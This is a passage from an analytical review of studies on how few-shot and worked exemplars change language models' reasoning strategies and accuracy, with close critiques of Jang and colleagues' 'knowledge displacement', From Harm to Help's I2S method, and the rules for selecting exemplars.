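The tests in the previous section mostly inferred a model's strategy from its answer. In April 2026, Jang and colleagues instead sorted reasoning traces by strategy, using science problems that a model can solve with a textbook formula. Ten exemplars made the model less likely to rely on the formula, even though the exemplars' answers came from that formula.

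With ten solved cases in the prompt, the model could estimate an answer from their numbers instead of using the formula. The exemplars were bare, so they contained no method to copy, and the result isn't strategy copying as defined earlier.

### Problems with a hidden quantity

Each problem gives some observations X and asks for a target Y that depends on hidden quantities Θ. The model has to work out the hidden quantities first and then calculate the target from them:

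Θ = g(X), Y = h(Θ)

In Jang and colleagues' illustration, an object measures 90 °C at the start, 72 °C after 5 minutes and 58 °C after 10, and the question is when it will reach 30 °C. Under Newton's law of cooling, the gap between the object's temperature and the room's shrinks by the same fraction in equal times. The unknowns are the room temperature and the rate of cooling. A room at 9 °C fits the readings, because the gaps are then 81, 63 and 49 degrees, each seven-ninths of the one before. At that rate the object reaches 30 °C after about 27 minutes. A straight line fitted to the three readings, which ignores the law, gives 18.5 minutes. The illustration prints a room temperature of 22 °C and an answer of 42.5 minutes, which don't fit its readings.

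The full set has 60 tasks, 12 each from biology, chemistry, economics, geoscience and physics. All use standard formulas from university courses, such as Snell's law for the bending of light. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on 50 versions of each task, each with different numbers, once without exemplars and once with ten, for a total of 6,000 traces. An older model, GPT-4o, labelled each trace by whether it used a formula, fitted a pattern to the exemplars or other numbers, or mixed the two. The table gives percentages without exemplars and then with ten.

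| Field | Formula-based | Fitted | Mixed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 100.0 → 80.3 | 0.0 → 2.0 | 0.0 → 17.7 | 88.3 → 72.7 |
| Chemistry | 91.8 → 81.3 | 7.7 → 13.0 | 0.5 → 5.7 | 66.0 → 59.8 |
| Physics | 99.8 → 93.8 | 0.0 → 2.2 | 0.2 → 4.0 | 85.0 → 85.2 |
| Biology | 87.8 → 74.7 | 10.7 → 14.3 | 1.5 → 11.0 | 71.2 → 72.5 |
| Geoscience | 85.7 → 65.7 | 13.2 → 19.0 | 1.2 → 15.3 | 55.3 → 68.7 |

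Jang and colleagues call the 6-to-20-point drop in formula-based traces "knowledge displacement." The table shows a less complete switch than that name suggests, since about four traces in five were still formula-based even with exemplars. The formula-based group shrank by 416 traces, while the mixed group grew by 302 and the fitted group by only 114.

### Why accuracy fell in one field and rose in another

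The share of formula-based traces fell by almost the same amount in economics and geoscience, yet accuracy fell by 15.7 points in economics and rose by 13.3 in geoscience. Jang and colleagues attribute this difference to how accurate the formula-based traces had been. In economics they were correct 88.3% of the time, so a trace that abandoned the formulas would probably do worse. In geoscience they were correct only 54.1% of the time, often because the model recalled the right law but used a textbook constant instead of a value from the data, so abandoning the formulas risked less accuracy. In biology, fitted traces were nearly as accurate as formula-based ones, and a shift of 13 points hardly changed overall accuracy.

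The counts of correct answers in each group bear this out only in part.

| Field and prompt | Formula-based | Fitted | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, no exemplars | 530 of 600 | – | – |
| Economics, ten exemplars | 377 of 482 | 5 of 12 | 54 of 106 |
| Geoscience, no exemplars | 278 of 514 | 51 of 79 | 3 of 7 |
| Geoscience, ten exemplars | 282 of 394 | 62 of 114 | 68 of 92 |

In economics, GPT-5.2 gave 94 fewer right answers with exemplars. About 45 of these were lost in the 118 traces that no longer used a formula, which produced 59 right answers instead of the roughly 104 expected at the 88.3% accuracy of formula-based traces without exemplars. The other 49 were lost in traces that still used a formula, whose accuracy fell to 78.2%. In geoscience, the model gave 80 more right answers with exemplars. By the same calculation, about 11 came from the change of strategy and the other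 69 from formula-based traces, whose accuracy rose from 54.1% to 71.6%.

This arithmetic assumes that the questions on which the model changed strategy were about as hard as the rest, which may not be true. Still, the exemplars apparently changed both how often the model used its formulas and how well it used them, and in geoscience the change in how well it used them seems to account for most of the effect.

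Two cases that Jang and colleagues print show what happened in single traces. The economics case asks for consumer surplus, the total by which buyers value a good above what they pay for it, in a Cournot market, where competing firms each choose how much to produce. In the simplest version, two identical firms have a cost of c per unit, and the price is a − bQ when total output is Q. Theory then gives

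Q = 2(a − c) / 3b, surplus = bQ² / 2

If a − c is 100 and b is 1.5, for example, output is 44.4 and the surplus is 1,481.5. Without exemplars, GPT-5.2 derived this surplus correctly in the printed case. With ten exemplars, it interpolated from their answers and got 1,544.8, about 4% too high. The rule it improvised also varied from trial to trial.

In the geoscience case, a particle settles through water of depth H in a time of 132.18, and the task is to find the settling time after the depth shifts by s. Without exemplars, the model calculated the speed, subtracted the shift from the depth and got 66.61, which is wrong. With exemplars, it found that the answers scaled with H + s, multiplied 132.18 by 1.496 and got the correct answer, 197.73.

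The second solution is consistent with the physics, because a particle falling at constant speed takes a time proportional to the distance, and the law gives exactly 132.18 × (H + s)/H once the sign is right. Jang and colleagues nevertheless describe it as pattern-fitting without physics. The model had previously chosen wrongly between adding and subtracting the shift, and the exemplars seem to have corrected that choice. Leaving out the two tasks with the most extreme changes in each field reduces the gain in geoscience from 13.3 points to 4.6 and the loss in economics from 15.7 to 9.2. One of the omitted geoscience tasks is in sedimentology, like this one.

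### How reliable the labels are

These findings all depend on how well GPT-4o labelled the traces. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 96% of the traces they checked. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 86% of all 6,000 traces were formula-based, so a program that labelled every trace "formula-based" would agree with people on roughly 86% of a random sample.

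The distinction between formula-based and mixed traces matters most, because nearly three-quarters of the shift was from the first to the second. A labeller might reasonably call a trace mixed if the model derives its answer from the formula and then compares it with an exemplar, which can only happen when the prompt contains exemplars. But the mixed traces in economics can't all have been of this harmless kind, because only about half of them ended in the right answer.

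Researchers have been sorting traces this way for some time. *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning* (2024) labelled them by hand for problems in propositional logic. Its attempt to train an automatic classifier on those labels remained unfinished. Models now do most of the labelling, and how much two labellers agree depends heavily on what they have to decide. Agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

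- Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, had people label the type of reasoning in traces, and kappa was only 0.15 to 0.48.
- In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), three small models labelled every sentence of a set of traces with a kappa of 0.72. They disagreed most about whether a model was correcting a mistake or changing its strategy.
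- Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into a model's reasoning and had another model judge how the first one recovered. Among the traces that did recover, the share labelled as silently ignoring the error ran from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the wording of the judge's instructions.

Choosing the categories is a separate problem. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, compared labels fixed in advance, such as backtracking, with categories that a model drew from the traces. Four annotators, who looked at 25 traces each, found the fixed labels reasonable in 51% of cases and the model's categories reasonable in 92 to 97%. Jang and colleagues also fixed their categories in advance, but theirs are easier to apply because each task has one known formula to look for.

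### Other models

Jang and colleagues repeated the accuracy comparison on three more models, with 30 versions of each task. They call one of these models DeepSeek V3.2, although their settings list an earlier V3 release.

| Model | Economics | Geoscience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.3 → 72.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 → 93.1 | 75.0 → 90.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.4 → 71.1 | 63.1 → 81.4 |
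| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.1 → 71.7 | 62.5 → 72.4 |

Accuracy followed the same pattern every time, but that doesn't establish that the other models changed strategy as GPT-5.2 did.

Something about the economics tasks themselves seems to make exemplars harmful, though the study doesn't identify what. Dwivedi and Soni argue that models with stronger prior knowledge gain less from exemplars, and a model that already does well in a field has more room to fall than to rise. But Claude was nearly perfect in biology as well as economics, and its biology score rose from 98.3% to 98.9% with exemplars. Economics was only Llama 4 Maverick's third-best field of the five, behind physics and chemistry, yet it had by far the largest loss.

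No other group appears to have repeated the experiment as of December 2026.

### When the exemplars show the derivation

The results so far bear only indirectly on few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, which uses worked exemplars. Jang and colleagues ran a control in which the exemplars contained full derivations. When these came from the same task as the question, accuracy was about 99%. The model only had to repeat the steps with new numbers, which is a useful form of strategy copying. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports a similar result for geometry, where reasoning models appeared to copy the steps in their exemplars as well as the link between questions and answers.

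The other half of the control used derivations from sibling tasks, which are related to the question but not the same. This is closer to practice, where people rarely have a worked solution to the exact problem they want solved. Accuracy in economics was 77.5%, higher than with bare exemplars of the right task (72.7%) but lower than with no exemplars (88.3%).

Jang and colleagues conclude that displacement persists when the examples include full derivations. This is very unlikely to be true in the original sense of "displacement", because solved examples of a different task contain no answers from which the model could interpolate. If examples of a related task lead the model to abandon the right formula, it is more likely because they supply another one. That would be harmful strategy copying, which is closer to the topic of few-shot chain-of-thought prompting than the main experiment is.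 But the model may equally have made errors it would otherwise have avoided because the prompt contained several long derivations irrelevant to its question.

Accuracy can't separate these two readings, but an experimenter could do so by applying the sibling task's formula to each question's numbers and counting how many wrong answers match the result. A second control would use equally long derivations from an unrelated field, which could distract the model but wouldn't offer a plausible formula.

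In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, distracting facts in worked exemplars did little harm to most models. On the easier logic problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 80% with or without the distracting facts, and 71% with no exemplars. But those exemplars came from the task being tested, so the result is only a rough guide to what happened in economics.

Worked exemplars can also draw out specialised knowledge. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) had models predict dementia from patients' medical histories. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.563 with a plain request to reason and 0.648 with worked exemplars. In this case, the exemplars directed one model, Qwen3-8B, to more relevant evidence. Its reasoning traces mentioned neurological signs or delirium in 80% of cases with exemplars and 13% without. Without them,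 it relied on broad markers such as high blood pressure.

### Removing the scientific vocabulary

Jang and colleagues suspected that a model recalls a formula because it recognises the words in the question, so they replaced the scientific terms with invented ones and left the mathematics unchanged. Without exemplars, accuracy fell from 55–88% to 2.5–14%. With ten exemplars, it was 22–40%. They concluded that the model recognises formulas by their vocabulary rather than reasoning its way to them.

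That verdict is harsh, because the test leaves out vocabulary that anyone would need to solve the problem. Three falling numbers with an invented name might follow Newton's law of cooling, a straight line or many other curves, and a physicist couldn't tell which without knowing that they were temperatures.

The scores with exemplars are more useful because they indicate how far fitting alone can get. In geoscience, fitting reached 32.2%, less than half of the 68.7% that GPT-5.2 scored with exemplars and the usual vocabulary, so it can't fully explain the good result in that field. A further test supports this. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 up to 20 exemplars of five invented relations that involved a hidden non-linear step, and even with all 20, its average accuracy was below 20% on each relation.

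### Four attempted remedies

If exemplars displace a formula that the model would otherwise use, a reminder in the prompt should help. Jang and colleagues tried four additions to a prompt with ten exemplars. The first named the formula. The second told the model to apply the scientific law rather than fit a pattern. The third had it check its answer from first principles afterwards, and the fourth had it state the formula before the exemplars appeared. The scores are percentages.

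| Prompt | Economics | Chemistry | Physics | Biology | Geoscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 88.3 | 66.0 | 85.0 | 71.2 | 55.3 |
| Ten exemplars | 72.7 | 59.8 | 85.2 | 72.5 | 68.7 |
| Formula named | 67.8 | 51.8 | 77.3 | 48.2 | 77.8 |
| Told not to fit | 69.0 | 49.7 | 81.0 | 48.6 | 76.2 |
| Checked afterwards | 62.8 | 53.0 | 72.3 | 46.1 | 70.3 |
| Formula stated first | 75.3 | 63.2 | 84.8 | 68.6 | 69.9 |

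None of them brought the economics or chemistry score back up to its level without exemplars. Having the model state the formula first came closest, but its gains of about 3 points over the plain exemplars could be chance, since there were only 20 trials per task.

The other three lowered scores in every field except geoscience, with a drop of about 25 points in biology. This doesn't fit well with the idea that exemplars suppress recall. A model that has just read the name of the formula doesn't need to recall it, yet GPT-5.2 did worse in economics with the name than without it. The model may have trouble applying the formula when the prompt contains ten other sets of numbers. That would fit the earlier finding that even the economics traces that used the formula became less accurate. The simplest remedy for economics problems of this kind is to leave out the exemplars.

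### Evidence that doesn't depend on the trace

A trace may not show the computation that produced the answer, and on easy problems the written steps often don't determine the answer. When Jia and Mu put a wrong step into Gemma 2 9B's solutions to GSM8K problems and had the model continue, it ended with a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, compared with 40.9% on the harder BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

Jang and colleagues therefore also looked at probabilities, in three models small enough to examine directly. For each of 300 questions they took two candidate answers. One was the true answer from the formula, and the other was the answer from a linear regression on the ten exemplars. They then measured how the exemplars changed the log-probability of each:

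Δ(y) = log p(y | x, ten exemplars) − log p(y | x, no exemplars)

| Model | Regression answer | True answer | Questions where the regression answer gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.37 | −1.70 | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.82 | −1.39 | 89.3% |
| Mistral 7B | +2.77 | −0.89 | 82.7% |

With natural logarithms, the figures for Qwen mean that the regression answer typically became about four times as probable and the true answer fell to less than a fifth of its former probability. Ten numbers in a prompt will make similar numbers more likely anyway, so the gain alone is weak evidence. The fall is stronger evidence because the true answer also resembles the exemplars' answers in size and format. The measurement can't show that GPT-5.2, a far larger model writing out its reasoning, behaves the same way.

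Jang and colleagues also compared the models' internal states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads, at the last word of each prompt. With exemplars, the states for different fields moved closer together in 8 or 9 of the 10 pairs of fields, by 7 to 10% on average. They interpret this as a sign that the models use one general fitting process in every field. But the states may have moved closer only because the exemplars added the same kind of list to every prompt.

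### The prompts and the model's settings

The two prompts in the main experiment differed in more than the exemplars. The one without exemplars ended with "Solve step by step." The other called the solved cases "Training examples" and the question a "Test example", and it ended with "Answer=" and a blank. Both began with a general instruction to show the reasoning, but the second prompt's layout resembles a curve-fitting exercise, which may explain some of the shift. Testing a prompt with ten exemplars that ended in the same request to solve step by step would show how much.

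GPT-5.2 also seems to have run without the long hidden reasoning it can do. Jang and colleagues set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when its reasoning effort is "none", which is also the default. If so, the steps in its traces were all the reasoning it did in words.

Reasoning before answering could matter a good deal here. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) tested how well models combine a written task description with examples to predict numbers. With reasoning switched on, four of six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6, came close to a reference predictor that weighs the description and examples by the rules of probability. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 both fell short of that predictor. Jang and colleagues leave open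 whether much more reasoning would remove the displacement they found.

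## Long worked solutions given to reasoning models

A reasoning model writes long reasoning even without an example in the prompt, so a worked exemplar helps less and may hurt performance. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that exemplars made its reasoning model R1 perform worse. Later that year, researchers measured losses of up to 35 percentage points in smaller reasoning models. Anthropic still recommends worked exemplars for its current models.

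### What developers report and advise

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on the model, lists R1's sensitivity to prompts among its limitations and states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". DeepSeek therefore advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without exemplars. The list gives no figures for the drop in performance and doesn't specify whether the exemplars contained reasoning.

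R1's training may be part of the reason. DeepSeek first trained a forerunner, R1-Zero, on prompts that contained only a short instruction and a question. This kind of training does little to teach a model to use solved problems in a prompt. DeepSeek didn't test this explanation.

OpenAI gives milder advice in *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to o3 and similar models that the company now files under legacy products. The guide tells developers to try a prompt without examples first. They can add a few if the output has to meet complex requirements, but examples that don't match the instructions may produce poor results. These are bare exemplars, inputs paired with desired outputs. The guide also advises against "chain-of-thought prompts", but it uses the term for requests such as "think step by step".

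OpenAI's later guides rarely mention worked exemplars. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advised against step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner prompts raised scores in internal tests of coding agents by roughly 10–15% and cut tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI's advice for making prompts leaner covers repeated instructions and tool descriptions as well as examples, so the gain can't be credited to removing exemplars. *Using GPT-6.2*, the newest of these guides, has no advice on worked exemplars.

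Anthropic is the only one of the four companies that explicitly recommends worked examples for reasoning models. According to its *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, these examples shape how Claude approaches similar problems in its own thinking. Anthropic advises developers to give the problem, the method and the expected answer, and to vary the examples enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns. In 2025, it illustrated this with a prompt that finds 15% of 80 by converting the percentage to 0.15 and multiplying, then asks for 35% of 240. It added that Claude might do better when left to think as it sees best.

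Google also recommends examples, but the ones it prints give only short answers, without reasoning. In Google's *Thinking prompting guide*, the prompt gives Mount Everest as the tallest mountain and the Pacific as the largest ocean, then asks for the longest river. The model answers "Amazon River" in the same short form, although most reference works name the Nile, so the examples evidently supplied the format but not the knowledge.

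Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a general guide to Gemini, recommends always including examples but warns that too many may make the model overfit to them. In one of its illustrations, the model has to choose the better of two explanations of snow. Without examples, it chooses the more detailed one. After two examples in which the shorter explanation wins, it chooses the shorter one, although the prompt never mentions length.

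The companies disagree less than it seems, because OpenAI and Google mostly mean examples without worked solutions, while Anthropic means examples with them. DeepSeek's report and Anthropic's advice are also compatible, because a model that follows the approach in its examples will do worse whenever that approach is worse than its own. But none of the companies published a test of the same reasoning model with and without worked examples.

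### Retrieved solutions in five models

*From Harm to Help* (September 2025) reports such a test on five open reasoning models. Three were Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The other two, with 7 and 32 billion, were distilled models that DeepSeek made by training smaller models on R1's output.

The exemplars came from OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of 114,000 problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Each exemplar included a long solution by R1. For every test question, a program retrieved up to three problems with the most similar wording and put them in the prompt with their solutions.

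The test questions came from AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, with 30 questions that have whole-number answers. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, compared with using no exemplars.

| Exemplars in the prompt | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
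|---|---|---|
| One | About 6 to 16 | 1 to 5 |
| Three | Up to 35 | 4 to 8 |

On AIME, a loss of 6 to 16 points is only two to five questions, so a single model's loss could partly be chance, even though the researchers averaged five runs. But all five models, including the 32-billion-parameter one, lost accuracy on both benchmarks, and they lost more as the number of exemplars grew.

The result for the distilled models is the most surprising. They had learned to reason from R1's solutions, so an unfamiliar style of reasoning can't explain their losses.

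The researchers describe the exemplars as high-quality and closely matched to the questions, but they were matched by wording, and two problems can share most of their words and still need different methods. The study compared similar exemplars only with no exemplars, so it doesn't show whether similarity made the losses larger or smaller. Using R1's solutions to unrelated problems as exemplars would have provided the missing comparison.

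### The digits and the chairs

The researchers attribute the losses to two kinds of failure. In the first, which they call semantic misleading, the model treats the exemplar's similar-looking problem as the same problem and copies steps from it. In the second, strategy transfer failure, the exemplar contains a useful method, but the model doesn't extract it or apply it properly.

Their main example of the first kind is the question about the digits 1 to 8 mentioned earlier. The exemplar's solution split the digits into two groups that each added up to around 18, in order to make two four-digit numbers nearly equal. The new question was about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18.

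The researchers treat this as a misapplied trick, but the conclusion is correct. A number is divisible by 11 if the difference between the two sums is a multiple of 11. The digits 1 to 8 add to 36, so the difference must be even, which rules out 11. A difference of 22 would require one sum to be 29, but the four largest digits add to only 26. The difference must therefore be 0, so both sums are 18.

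The trace may still show copying, because the model seems to have taken the number from the exemplar without this argument. But the copied step can't by itself have caused a wrong answer. The model could have made an error elsewhere, for example by leaving out the requirement that a number divisible by 22 end in an even digit. That requirement halves the count from 4,608 to 2,304.

In the example of the second kind, people choose seats in a row of 16 chairs so that nobody sits between two others. The exemplar had a rule against neighbouring pairs, and its solution listed every forbidden pair (A–B, B–C and so on). The researchers wanted the model to use the same method and list the forbidden patterns in the new question, which are any three occupied chairs in a row. Instead, the model assumed that no two people could sit next to each other. For eight people, that leaves 9 possible sets of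 chairs instead of 2,907.

This could just as well be a failure of the researchers' first kind. The exemplar's rule bans neighbouring pairs, so the model may have copied the rule while missing the method. It may also have misread the question, as people easily do, in which case the error has nothing to do with the exemplar.

A physics case from their appendix is clearer. The question was how far an unstable particle travels before it decays. The exemplar calculated the particle's lifetime at rest, multiplied it by a factor γ because moving particles live longer, and then found the distance. The model skipped the multiplication, so its distance was too short by that factor. The exemplar's strategy fitted the question, so the model would have got the right answer by copying it more faithfully.

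Selected cases like these can show that a type of error occurs, but not how often it occurs or whether the exemplar caused it. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model got 58% of AIME questions wrong without exemplars, so it would have made many errors anyway. Establishing the cause would require repeated runs with and without the exemplar, as described in the first section.

In one experiment, the researchers let the model write its reasoning with an exemplar in the prompt, then removed the exemplar before the model answered. On the two models tested, this worked better than leaving the exemplar in place but worse than never including it. At least part of the harm therefore seems to arise while the model writes its reasoning.

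### Could prompt length explain the losses?

R1's solutions are so long that length alone could explain some of the losses. The retrieved reasoning averaged 6,142 tokens for AIME and 2,994 for GPQA, and the longest was nearly 15,000. The researchers suspected that such long prompts confuse models, and they used only one exemplar in their later experiments.

Long prompts also leave less room for the model's own reasoning. The study's settings limit the context to 32,000 tokens, which normally covers the prompt and the output together. Three average AIME exemplars with their answers take up about 20,700 tokens, which would leave around 11,000 for the model. Three of the longest wouldn't fit. For comparison, DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero up to 32,768 tokens for a single output in training and later doubled that limit.

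If a model runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer, it gets the question wrong even if it has copied nothing from the exemplars. This would also explain why the losses grew with each added exemplar and were larger on AIME, where the exemplars were about twice as long. It explains the loss from a single exemplar less well, because about 25,000 tokens would usually have remained.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 behaves erratically and often produces nonsensical text when its input or its own reasoning becomes too long. It also reports that R1 favours information in the prompt over its own knowledge when the two conflict. The first finding suggests that length causes the losses, while the second suggests that the exemplars' content does, so the study doesn't settle which is responsible.

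Replacing the exemplars with unrelated text of equal length would help separate the causes, as would reserving the same number of tokens for the model's output in every condition. It would be even simpler to count the answers that were cut off because the model ran out of tokens.

### Turning an exemplar into a lesson

The researchers' remedy, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), is a three-step method that lets the model learn from one exemplar without having the exemplar's full solution in view when it answers.

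1. The model receives the exemplar's question and the new question, and writes a comparison of their structure, concepts and likely methods. The prompt tells it not to solve anything yet.
2. The model receives the exemplar's solution and the comparison. It writes down only the techniques that are likely to carry over to the new question.
3. The model solves the new question with the help of these notes. The exemplar's solution is no longer in the prompt.

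For the digits problem, a good comparison would show that both questions use the digits 1 to 8, but one is about closeness and the other about divisibility. The notes might then suggest looking at the sums of two groups of digits, and the model would have to work out what those sums must be.

The separation is less complete than the researchers describe. They say that the final step should depend only on the new question and the reasoning derived for it, but their printed prompt for multiple-choice questions still contains the exemplar's question and the comparison. So the similar wording that they blame for copying remains, even though the solution has been removed.

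A longer version, I2S+, adds as many as three rounds of revision. In each round, the model proposes checks of its reasoning, such as recalculating a result or questioning an assumption. It then picks the most promising check and uses it to revise the reasoning.

Both versions take more computation than a direct answer, so the researchers compared them with self-consistency, or majority voting, without exemplars. They matched I2S with 3 votes and I2S+ with 32, based on how many times each method presents the new question to the model. The scores are percentages.

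| Benchmark and model | Direct answer | I2S | 3 votes | I2S+ | 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, R1-distilled 7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME, R1-distilled 14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| GPQA, R1-distilled 7B | 51.3 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| GPQA, R1-distilled 14B | 59.5 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
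| GPQA, Qwen3 1.7B | 39.0 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 42.4 | 41.9 |

Both versions beat direct answering everywhere in the table, but most of the advantage disappears against voting. I2S is ahead of 3 votes by 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME, which is less than one question out of 30, and by at most 0.2 points on GPQA. I2S+ scores lower than 32 votes on AIME with all three models, but higher on GPQA with two of them.

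The figures for I2S+ also slightly overstate its performance. For each model and benchmark, they match the best score from the three rounds of revision, and nobody could know the best round in advance. If every model had completed all three rounds, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model would have scored 54.1% on GPQA instead of 55.2%.

Two methods that make the same number of calls can use different amounts of computation, because calls differ greatly in length. Three votes require three full solutions, while I2S requires one solution and two sets of notes but also requires processing a long exemplar. The study doesn't compare total tokens, so either method could use less computation.

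GPT-4.1 had the largest reported gain, from 34% to 48% on AIME. OpenAI doesn't class it as a reasoning model, so the extra steps may have helped mainly by making it reason for longer. The study reports the voting comparison only for the three open models, so it doesn't rule this out. The reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points on AIME, which is less than one question, and 1.7 points on GPQA.

On open-ended questions, the results also depend on GPT-4.1 because it wrote the reference answers and judged whether the other models' answers agreed with them. With I2S+, the distilled 14-billion-parameter model's score on general questions rose from 57.7% to 68.4%, while the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 51.3% to 49.3%.

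I2S seems to avoid most of the harm of putting a long solution directly in the prompt, which is useful if a system has to include exemplars for another reason. There is only weak evidence that the exemplar itself contributes anything. A better test would run the same three steps with an unrelated exemplar, or have the model write general advice for itself without an exemplar.

### Why Cheng and colleagues found so little effect

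R1's solutions hardly changed the accuracy of the models Cheng and colleagues tested, but clearly lowered accuracy in *From Harm to Help*. The two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Cheng and colleagues | *From Harm to Help* |
|---|---|---|
| Models given R1's solutions | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), without training in long reasoning | Qwen3 and R1-distilled models, with training in long reasoning |
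| Test questions | School word problems and the MATH competition set | AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond |
| Exemplar problems | From the same benchmark as the question | The most similarly worded of 114,000 problems |
| R1 solutions per prompt | Up to four | Up to three |
| Choice of words | Always the most probable, one run | Partly random, five runs |

The difficulty of the questions is probably a large part of the explanation. A model that can already solve a school problem has a reliable method, so an example that uses a different one is unlikely to change its answer. On AIME, where the open models solved half the questions or fewer, the model often has no reliable method and may be more likely to follow the one in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest this, since exemplars lowered accuracy more consistently on MATH than on the easier GSM8K.

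Harder problems also tend to have longer solutions, so any effect of prompt length was probably much weaker in the earlier study.

The exemplar's similarity to the question could also matter. Exemplars from the same benchmark are the same general type of problem as the question, but a search through 114,000 problems can find one that shares whole phrases with it. If similar wording leads models to copy steps, this search would produce the strongest effect.

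The effect of training in long reasoning is harder to assess. A model that writes thousands of tokens has more chances both to copy from the exemplar and to detect that a copied step doesn't fit. Cheng and colleagues left open what role exemplars should play for reasoning models.

DeepSeek made the distilled Qwen models by training Qwen2.5 models further on R1's output, so researchers could test the effect of that training separately. Giving the original and distilled 14-billion-parameter models the same exemplars, on both GSM8K and AIME, would show whether the training or the difficulty of the questions makes the difference. The output limit would have to be high enough that neither model is cut off before finishing its answer.

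### Tasks on which exemplars help

Exemplars don't harm reasoning models on every task. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025) tests whether models can execute simple programs step by step without mistakes. A distilled model with 70 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained several step-by-step exemplars and the researchers took a majority vote over its answers. Some of the improvement came from the vote, so it is unclear how much the exemplars contributed.

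The exemplars also seem to have made the model's reasoning more direct. On the shortest programs, its reasoning averaged 1,820 tokens with 4 exemplars and 1,290 with 32. Copying the exemplars' strategy is an advantage here, as in the last-letter task, because executing a program means following a given procedure exactly, which leaves little room for a better method.

The 2026 results mentioned earlier also differ by task. Exemplars seemed to help reasoning models with geometry but made almost no difference when GPT-5 compared research ideas.

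## Comparisons of ways to choose exemplars

From 2022 to 2024, researchers proposed many rules for choosing which solved problems to use as exemplars in a prompt. They compared these rules by accuracy, mostly on models that are now old. The rules are based on different ideas of why exemplars help, so they carry different risks of strategy copying.

| Rule | Exemplars it puts in the prompt | Why they should help | Likely effect on strategy copying |
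|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written set | The same few for every question | They show what a worked solution looks like | Every question gets the same few strategies |
| Similarity | The solved problems most like the question | Similar problems need similar methods | A strong pull towards one strategy, right or wrong |
| Diversity | One from each group of similar problems | A varied set covers more skills | No single strategy dominates |
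| Most steps | The problems with the longest solutions | Hard problems contain the skills that easy ones need | The model may copy the length too |
| Uncertainty | Problems on which the model's answers vary | They supply what the model lacks | The model has no settled method of its own to fall back on |
| Self-written | Problems the model invents and solves first | Recalling a related problem brings back its method | The model may repeat its own mistakes |

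The last column follows from how the rules work. The studies behind them hardly ever counted strategies.

### Similar questions with wrong solutions

To apply the similarity rule, a program converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar wording and meaning. It then picks the solved problems whose embeddings are closest to the new question's. This normally requires a large pool of problems that people have already solved.

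Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, tried to replace human-written solutions with generated ones. They had GPT-3 solve the benchmark's own questions after the words "Let's think step by step" and used its solutions as exemplars, whether or not they were correct. On the 600 questions of MultiArith, GPT-3 scored 78.7% without exemplars, 82.8% with eight exemplars similar to the test question, and 86.2% with eight chosen at random.

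In one question, a chef has to cook 15 potatoes, has already cooked 8, and needs 9 minutes for each, and GPT-3 had to work out how long the rest would take. Zhang and colleagues print two of the similar exemplars, both about chefs and potatoes, and in both GPT-3 had calculated the time for all the potatoes instead of the rest. Given the similar exemplars, GPT-3 repeated this mistake and answered 135. With random exemplars it correctly answered 63, although one of those exemplars was also wrong. It added the number of children to the price of a meal, a mistake that doesn't obviously apply to the potato question.

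Zhang and colleagues call this "misleading by similarity". Of the 128 questions that GPT-3 got wrong without exemplars, it still got 46.9% wrong with similar exemplars and 25.8% with random ones. If these percentages come from the same runs as the overall scores, GPT-3 also got about 43 questions wrong with similar exemplars that it had solved without any, and about 50 with random ones. The disadvantage of similar exemplars was therefore that they corrected fewer existing errors, because GPT-3's wrong solution to one potato problem became an exemplar for the next.

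Choosing exemplars similar to the test question did not lower accuracy when people had written the solutions. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, GPT-3 scored 39.7% with similar exemplars and 36.2% with random ones. On GSM8K, the scores were 48.0% and 47.6%.

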